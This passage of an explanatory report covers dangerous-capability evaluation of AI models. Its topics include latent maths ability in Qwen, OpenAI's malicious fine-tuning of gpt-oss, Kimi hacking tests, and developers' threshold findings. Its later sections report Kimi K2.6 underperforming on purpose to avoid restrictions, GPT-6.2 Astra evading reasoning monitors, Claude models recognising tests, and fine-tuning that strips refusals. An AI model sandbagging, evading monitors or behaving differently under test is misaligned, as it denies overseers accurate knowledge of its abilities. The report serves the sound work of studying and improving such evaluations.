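O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This hardly helped, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess. A higher multiple-choice score after retraining may therefore reflect better guessing, so developers need other kinds of questions to check whether the knowledge has come back.

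Filtering can support an argument that a model lacks a capability, but WMDP-Bio measures only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse may require other abilities, such as using tools.

### A masked ability in a small maths model

A harmless experiment from 2026 shows that a model can score far below its real ability. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra changed 131,072 of the weights, or about 0.016%. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

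Before Astra's edit, Qwen kept repeating itself in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, until it ran out of tokens. In the MIT tests, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After the edit, 33.1% did.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. The unedited Qwen scored 6.7%, and 93.3% of its answers reached the limit. Every answer it finished was correct. The score therefore measured how often Qwen finished within the limit, and was almost no evidence of how much maths it could do.

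Claude fixed the problem differently from Astra, by changing 6,144 weights near Qwen's output. This made Qwen's choice of words more random, the word "Wait" less likely, and the marker that ends its thinking more likely. Qwen's score rose to 58.1%. Such a small change to a few word probabilities can't have taught Qwen any algebra, so Qwen must already have been able to solve these problems.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compared Astra's edit with ordinary training, which the MIT experiment had not done. Syed fine-tuned a small number of Qwen's weights on correct answers that Qwen itself had written to other maths problems with thinking mode off, so the training contained no solutions from a person or a stronger model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen's score in thinking mode rose from 15.4% to 39.0% when Syed trained 140 weights, and to 45.5% with 139,750. Fifty examples were enough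 for most of the gain. The training took between two and nine minutes on one GPU, while the Russian business magazine Инк reported that Astra's successful editing session took about 20.3 hours.

Qwen scored 41.0% with thinking mode off before any edit, which is the best evidence that it already had the ability. The training removed the fault that kept thinking mode from working. It did not make Qwen better at maths, since the model scored 40.2% to 41.4% with thinking mode off after Syed's edits.

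The table shows Qwen's scores under different conditions. Small differences between rows mean little because the studies used different token limits, settings and scoring rules.

| Change | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None, in thinking mode | 6.7% to 15.4% |
| More random choice of words | 19.6% |
| Thinking mode off | 41.0% |
| Syed's edit of 140 weights | 39.0% |
| Astra's edit | 48.1% |
| Claude's edit | 58.1% |
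| Astra's edit with a weakened edit by Syed | 62.2% |

A tester could have made either of the changes in the second and third rows without changing the weights. Turning thinking mode off would have revealed most of the hidden ability, but Qwen solved more than that 41% of the problems once it could think at length without getting stuck. The highest score is slightly inflated because Syed used the test problems to choose the best of three edit strengths, but adding an even weaker version of Syed's edit also improved on Astra's edit alone.

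The number of weights changed is a poor guide to how accessible an ability already was. When Syed trained 1,398 weights in random positions, Qwen scored 16.3%, compared with 42.9% for the same number of well-chosen weights. With 139,750 weights, random positions worked nearly as well as chosen ones. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra searched three separate times for an edit that would improve Qwen's maths. One edit changed 1,023 weights and raised Qwen's score by 29 points, while another changed about a million and raised it by five points.

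A tester who made only the weaker of these attempts could have concluded that Qwen had little hidden ability. In the MIT experiment, the result also depended on how many times Astra could run Qwen on practice problems. Astra raised the score to only 14.1% with 25 rounds of practice, but to 48.1% with 50.

### An ability that did not appear

The MIT team ran the same procedure on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model from Google that rarely gets stuck. Its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. When Kundu repeated the experiment, the score fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* explains that Gemma made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which had no single cause that an edit could fix. The MIT researchers concluded that editing can remove obstacles to an existing ability but may not be able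 to create a new one.

Before editing, Qwen and Gemma scored almost the same, 7.9% and 6.8%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have judged both models to be about equally far below a threshold of, say, 30%. But one could score about twice that threshold, while the other showed no sign of getting near it.

Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast within Qwen. Astra's edits raised Qwen's score by 37 points on a test of following instructions, but by less than one point on tests of medical and general knowledge. One would expect this if Qwen had been failing to finish tasks it could do, but lacked many of the facts needed for the other tests.

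Gemma's result is a failed attempt at elicitation, so it is weaker evidence than Qwen's success. Astra may have missed an obstacle that was harder to find than a loop, though this is less likely because two different editors failed and Astra had 50 rounds of practice with Gemma. A useful next step would be to train Gemma on its own correct answers, as Syed did with Qwen. A large, rapid gain would suggest that Gemma already had the ability. Training on other people's solutions would be harder to interpret, because it could teach Gemma algebra it had not previously learned.

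## Fine-tuning a model towards harm before its release

Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone can train them further, so tests of the released version don't cover the many models that people may make from it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, points out that most AI safety policy relies on a few companies being able to intervene on their own platforms, which they cannot do once a model runs on other people's computers.

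In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable of harm as they could make it, and then tested it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

### How OpenAI trained the model

The researchers played the part of an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

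Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. The rest was meant to increase its skill in biology and cybersecurity, with a separate version of the model for each field. OpenAI's safety rules also cover a model's ability to speed up AI research, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

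The researchers trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on public and internal sets of biology questions. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line, hacking tools and the web. They blocked websites that contained solutions so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

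The threshold was OpenAI's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The researchers had no direct test of this, so they used proxy tasks and compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

### Biology results

The table shows percentage scores on OpenAI's four biology tests. The scores come from the paper's charts, as transcribed in Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary with the same title as the paper. For the other open-weight models, the table gives the best score on each test among DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from Chinese companies. Where OpenAI reports two figures for experts, the table gives both.

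| Test | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | o3 | Best other open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 68% | 76% | 77% | 75% | 63%, 80% |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0% | 72% | 72% | 77% | 20% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 27% | 28% | 39% | 24% | 42%, 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 23% | 26% | 32% | 18% | 36% |

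Testing only the released version can understate a model's capability. The model scored zero in the second row because it refused every question. After training removed the refusals, it scored 63%, even without web access or extra biology training.

Fine-tuning did much less to improve the model's ability to find errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues created training data specifically for this skill, yet the score on ProtocolQA rose by less than two points. The original model already answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward. This makes it more likely that the model was near a real limit, at least for this kind of training. But the errors that o3 invented for the training data may have prepared the model poorly for those in the test.

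The case that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in biology depended heavily on whether it could debug a protocol. METR (2025), which reviewed the study, explains that o3 was close to the threshold at the time and had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests protocol debugging. OpenAI had also recently begun treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

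gpt-oss and o3 were also closer than they appear in the table. o3's lead on TroubleshootingBench amounts to about three of its 52 questions. On tacit knowledge, the text of the paper puts gpt-oss one point ahead, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and on average gpt-oss scored about the same as o3. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 in a wider assessment that included design tasks and manual probing.

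The version of a model with the most training does not always score highest. On one of SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss solved 42% of the virology problems after training to remove refusals, but only 36% after the full course of biology training, according to the scores that Paper Notes transcribed. The drop is about six questions out of 101 and could be chance, but it is another reason to test several versions and keep the highest score.

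### Cybersecurity results

Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. Training could not help by removing refusals, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Web access also helped little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

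The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful transcripts from a precursor of o3, and had it propose several possible next steps and choose the best. Neither method raised its score by more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges, if a challenge counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

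OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, with 30 runs on each. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Since Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional to solve all five, this is good evidence that gpt-oss could not carry out a harder attack by itself with the same tools. But because every model scored zero, the test can't show how close any of them is to succeeding.

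The reasons for failure are less reassuring, because a better scaffold might compensate for some of them. The model misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches, guessed at answers and misused its tools, which are general weaknesses in working as an agent. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones, which track progress and delegate work to other agents, have improved results in other studies. According to the model card, the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds.

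### Below the threshold, or no worse than what exists

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High capability threshold even after this training. It also concluded that releasing the model would add little to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models, which is a claim about the effect of the release rather than the model's capability.

A new model can exceed the threshold and still add little to the capability that is already available. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on some test, an existing open-weight model can reach 55 after fine-tuning, and a new one can reach 56. Releasing the new model would add only one point, even though it is over the threshold. There is a reasonable, though limited, argument for releasing it, because an attacker who already has a model at 55 gains little from the new one, and withholding it would deprive everyone else of its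 benefits.

The argument becomes weaker when every developer uses it. If the best open-weight model scores 40 and each new release adds three points, the fourth release reaches 52 and crosses the threshold, though each of the four developers could truthfully say it added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the difference a release makes.

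The result of the comparison also depends on when a developer makes it. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI says these two were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. A developer whose model is clearly ahead may be able to pass the comparison just by waiting for a less cautious competitor to release a similar model.

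The test conditions favoured gpt-oss, since OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm or give them web access in its own biology tests. OpenAI therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. Even so, gpt-oss outperformed all three on both tests of finding errors in protocols. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, but amounted to only about four of the 52 questions. If novices are held back by difficulty debugging experiments, gpt-oss may have added the most capability where they need it.

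Two models with similar scores may also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. One may be easier to fine-tune or cheaper to run. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. An attacker could also use different models for different tasks. No open-weight model was consistently the best in OpenAI's biology tests, so combining them could work better than any individual score suggests.

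### Can one team stand in for everyone?

OpenAI's researchers had advantages that few attackers could match, including their training system, internal data and access to o3. They could probably do more with the model than a small criminal group could, but less than a state or, as Redwood argued, the whole research community.

A seven-figure budget could buy very different amounts of training. *The “Bubble” of Risk* (Wei, 2025) gives a price of about $36 for eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At that price, $1 million buys about 220,000 hours, roughly a tenth of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and the whole run would cost about $9.5 million. Wallace and colleagues don't say how much computation their fine-tuning used, so other people cannot tell how much an attacker would need to exceed it.

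However, attackers may not need much money. Wei and other Princeton researchers found that $36 of computation could raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%. They tried repeated attempts, longer runs, rewriting the prompt after failures, training the model on its own successes, and improving the agent's workflow. Rewriting the prompt was the most promising.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI gaining no more than a few points in cybersecurity. The most likely explanation is that gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, which left less to gain from simple methods. The gain from a given budget therefore has to be measured for each model. Wei recommends plotting performance against cost to show what attackers with different budgets could achieve. The curve would also show whether the score was still rising when the developer stopped.

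OpenAI's experiment also did not test some methods. The researchers did most of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, on fairly small datasets that included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much of certain biology data, and the two did about equally well in biology. The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker would not gain much quickly by training on more biology text. But halving some datasets is different from removing dangerous documents, and the researchers acknowledge among their limitations that restoring the documents could help.

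People who intend no harm could also contribute to it. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for drug research and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then develop further. METR notes that OpenAI placed this case outside the review's scope because the start-up would have more resources than the attacker in the study.

### What the outside reviewers said

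OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft and details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones.

Some of these changes affected the results. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI replaced an earlier version that had overestimated performance. METR also asked for biology training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with errors inserted by o3. The reviewers' concerns also partly led to TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online.

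OpenAI rejected a proposal to measure what an attacker could do by using a closed model and switching to an open-weight model whenever the closed one refuses. It said closed models rarely refuse the harmless proxy tasks, so the tests would show little about combining the two. That is a reasonable objection to using those tasks, but the risk from such a combination remains unmeasured.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High threshold, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology internally before testing, but it did not share them with METR. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below all the expert figures on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but not what combination of scores would have stopped the release.

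The review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR's confidentiality agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for its published account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

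### Open-weight releases in 2026

Testing models after fine-tuning them for particular dangerous tasks was never common. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, reports that only OpenAI had committed to this testing, and that there was limited evidence that the company was doing it. The gpt-oss study is evidence that OpenAI has done it, but the published tests of Moonshot AI's open-weight models in 2026 do not use the same approach.

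Moonshot, a Chinese company, made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. They could run only some of their tests because of limitations of the hosted service, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report no results for a fine-tuned version. Moonshot later released the weights.

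K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the flaws were a random sample, 41 failures would put K3's success rate at this below about 7%, but only when K3 is run as the institutes ran it.

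In the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Fine-tuning could only add to that evidence. For harder targets, the institutes' results are a lower bound on what people can do now that they have the weights.

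How much K3 added to what was already available depends on which models count as available. K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker without special access might therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

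What is available also changes quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that open-weight models are quickly following closed ones, and that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored 0% on one of its tests of long cyberattacks. Closed models have since begun to succeed. The zeros that gpt-oss and o3 scored on OpenAI's simulated networks were evidence about 2025 models, so a developer can't reuse them for a new release.

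In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish its weights by early November. This time it had removed material about hacking from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a version of the argument from what is already available. If the frontier includes closed models, an open-weight model could meet this aim and still greatly increase what people without access to those models can do.

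K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability but didn't reverse it. The announcement, as The Indian Express reports it, includes no test after fine-tuning, which an attacker would use to try to recover the 9.5 points. Refusals offer little protection against such attackers. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes how independent researchers removed the safeguards of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, with $500 of fine-tuning.

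Moonshot is well placed to run the missing test because it already has the unfiltered version to use as a control. It could train both versions on the same hacking exercises and publish how much computation the filtered one needs to catch up. The filtering would hardly matter to an attacker if a few hundred dollars of training closed the gap, but if the gap remained after a million dollars of training, Moonshot would have much better evidence that the filtering limits what attackers can do.

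## What developers report when a model nears a threshold

OpenAI concluded in 2025 that gpt-oss stayed below its biology threshold, even after training meant to make the model dangerous. Developers find this kind of conclusion harder to support with each stronger model. Their published finding on a capability may then change from "ruled out" to "cannot rule out", and later to "reached".

The finding depends on how the range of plausible values for a model's best performance compares with the threshold. The table gives an example with a threshold of 50 points on a test.

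| Finding | Plausible range for the model's best score | What Anthropic's 2025 policy required |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 20 to 35 | Existing protections could stay |
| Cannot rule out | 40 to 60 | Stricter protections |
| Reached | 55 to 70 | Stricter protections |

Anthropic explains that its policy required stricter protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. To keep the lighter protections, Anthropic had to show that the model lacked the relevant ability.

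### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic determined that its baseline protections at the time, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), were enough for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but expected that later models might need more. It began preparing the stricter ASL-3 protections, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model with these protections, and said it did not yet know whether the model needed them.

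Anthropic later wrote that Opus 4's improved test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Most of the evidence was about biology. In the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic lists tests of the model's knowledge of biological weapons and its ability to complete long virology tasks, solve virology problems with images, and evade the checks companies make on orders for synthetic DNA. Experts also tested the model by hand. The test closest to the threshold was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet.

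According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), people who used Opus 4 produced plans 2.53 times as good as the internet-only group's. Anthropic judged this close enough to the level of concern that it could not rule out needing ASL-3. Two groups' plans also differ by chance, so when a result is near a cut-off, the true effect may be on either side of it.

The ratio is also hard to interpret without the baseline. If the internet-only plans scored 10 out of 100, multiplying by 2.53 would give about 25, and a plan with that score might still be useless. If they scored 30, it would give about 76. A written plan is also a proxy for a working weapon, which would take laboratory skill as well.

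Anthropic chose to apply the protections and keep testing, rather than settle the matter with more tests before the release. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That makes sense when unnecessary protections would inconvenience customers somewhat, but missing ones could contribute to mass deaths. The choice was also easier because the protections were nearly ready. A company that had prepared nothing would have had to delay its model, and would have had a stronger motive to read 2.53 as reassuring.

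The new protections included classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are so large that these limits would force a thief to copy them slowly, giving the company time to notice. These measures are meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, but not governments.

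Precaution has continued to have drawbacks for Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a 2026 reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a critic. Amodei says the company keeps strict biology safeguards because of worrying results in trials like this one, and because it has blocked possible attempts to develop weapons. But the classifiers also block legitimate biologists, and some competitors advertise that their models are more permissive.

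Although Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, it still had to rule out abilities that would require the next level, ASL-4, and its tests included a separate round of expert probing for that purpose. Each time a developer gives up on ruling out one threshold, it has to show that the model stays below a higher one, where the harm would be greater and the tests are usually harder to build.

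### Who has to prove what

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. In November, it determined that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met that level, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI released both models anyway. It gave only a small group of approved users access to the version of Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests. It also strengthened its monitoring and its containment of models during internal training and testing. Once a developer accepts that a model has reached a threshold, the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards like these rather than on capability tests.

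OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High level for AI self-improvement and that Sol did not. It gave the models five kinds of task, such as finding out why a research experiment had failed and shortening the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz notes that the two models were very close on OpenAI's index of general capability but differed substantially on several other tests. The finding that Sol is below the threshold therefore depends on which tests one trusts.

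Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous. If a model scores under the alert threshold, the company treats that as settling any doubt about newer models until the next regular test. The gap between the two levels therefore has to allow for several months of progress, as well as for tests that don't bring out a model's full capability. OpenAI, in contrast, acted in August on a doubt about a model that was still in training.

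Anthropic replaced its policy in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes version 3 as relying on flexibility and on whether the company can make a "strong argument" that risk is low. Anthropic must still make that argument, but the policy no longer fixes what it must do if doubts remain. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the ASL-3 protections still apply to its models. Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

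### When the estimate straddles the threshold

A dispute about AI research in late 2026 shows how much the burden of proof can matter. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that dramatically speed up AI development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speedup to AI.

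Suppose the threshold were a doubling of the pace, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A rule that required proof of danger would not apply, but a rule that required proof of safety would. More research might take months to narrow the range.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the study, went further and said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

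A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given METR's estimate, Anthropic could not be confident in that judgment. In Anthropic's favour, the estimate was for a different internal model, and METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that was better at AI research than the released version.

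Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish called proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the range should be narrower.

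In biology, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its second, higher threshold. Anthropic had teams use the model on research tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

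The low feasibility scores suggest that the model's capability is below the threshold. The time saved is evidence against this, but it relies on participants' guesses about how they would have managed without the model, which are weaker evidence than a comparison group. The teams also reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, so the feasibility scores may understate what it can do. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold, but asked how high the numbers would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise. Without an answer, the size of the safety margin is unknown.

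### How developers draw out the scores

A developer can test versions of a model that its customers never see, such as the helpful-only version and snapshots, which are copies saved partway through training. If an early snapshot does well on a dangerous task and the finished model does badly, later training may have taught the model to refuse or hide the ability.

Anthropic used both for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. It checked its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors, unhelpful answers, and any sign that the model had considered these. It also rated how unusual or worrying each transcript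 was.

A researcher then reviewed the grader's findings on every transcript that showed any sign of sandbagging or had a concern rating of at least 3 out of 10. The researcher found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. Anthropic also examined cases where scores fell sharply from earlier to later snapshots and found no problem.

If the 1,000 transcripts were independent and the grader missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of explicit sandbagging would be 0.3%, but that rate is across four versions. If each version supplied a quarter of the sample, the bound for the final model alone would be about 1.2%. Neither bound rules out sandbagging on a few important tasks, because those tasks might account for few or none of the sampled transcripts.

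The larger uncertainty is whether the grader could recognise sandbagging at all. Anthropic calls the check "lightweight" and says it could easily miss sufficiently subtle sandbagging if the model did not state its intention. In AISI's auditing game, the testers who read transcripts mistook Cedar's deliberate mistakes for honest ones. Comparing snapshots has a similar weakness, because a model that hid an ability throughout training would show no drop in performance.

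Anthropic argues that a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at least sometimes in its written reasoning. This assumes that the reasoning has no hidden meaning. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on paraphrased versions of its reasoning and found no loss of performance, so the model did not seem to rely on information hidden in the exact wording. Mowshowitz objects that the test used competition maths problems, where a model would have nothing to hide.

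After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues recommended fine-tuning a version of the model on the dangerous tasks themselves, but none of the versions in this sample was trained that way. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges that it under-elicited Opus 4.6 in a test of whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Anthropic therefore had little confidence in the result, and it had no other test to replace this one.

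In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives the model a harmful side task to carry out in secret, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor under two of three conditions. Anthropic ruled out refusal and thought sandbagging very unlikely, because the model did well in other settings. Those results are reasonable evidence that the model doesn't underperform as a general habit, but weaker evidence that it doesn't underperform only on tests of secret sabotage. Mowshowitz suggests looking for mismatches between dangerous skills and related harmless ones. A model that could design difficult experiments in ordinary virology but failed at simpler dangerous ones would deserve a closer look.

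### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Tests often have tidy instructions, invented company names, or convenient opportunities to misbehave, and a model may have learned from its training data to recognise these.

Knowing that it is being tested lowers a model's capability score only if this also gives the model a reason to do worse. If a model recognises a maths exam and still tries its best, its score is valid. But when it recognises a test of weapons knowledge, it might refuse to answer, or it might underperform to avoid restrictions, as Kimi K2.6 did when a note said that high scores would count as a sign of danger.

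The problem is more direct in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running more of the same tests would make this figure more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the real rate.

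The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it remarks on it, but this misses awareness the model doesn't express. Opus 4.6 made such remarks less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's further analysis showed that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. AISI also found that Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising one when asked.

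Researchers can also look for the patterns in a model's internal activity that occur when it recognises a test, and suppress them while it runs. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while its other results changed little. This suggests that its good behaviour in tests partly depended on recognising that it was being tested.

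Another interpretation, from Mowshowitz, is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse in ordinary conversations too. Suppressing that thought would then make the model worse at spotting misuse, rather than revealing how it normally behaves. The suppression also affected what the model said about being tested more than it affected unstated awareness, so the experiment may have underestimated how much the model's behaviour depends on awareness.

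OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. It also scored slightly lower on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. It may have, but other outside results were mixed, and evaluators often get different results when they use different tasks and prompts. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could fine-tune the model on some of the tasks and see whether the difference disappears.

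Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It also lists the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic thinks, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. These limitations matter because the report's argument relies partly on the models' limited ability.

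### When safety rests on limited ability

Anthropic has even used inability arguments to support its claims about alignment. One of the main claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic supports this claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and describing how realistic the tests were. METR (2026) reviewed the report and warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment. Anthropic later gave METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to reflect the revisions.

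Anthropic trusts the alignment results partly because it thinks the model is not capable enough to fake them, and it trusts the capability results partly because it has seen no sign that the model is faking. This reasoning is circular, and a sufficiently capable and deceptive model could fake both. Avoiding the circularity requires evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as results after training it on the test tasks, or evidence from earlier models that were too weak to deceive anyone.

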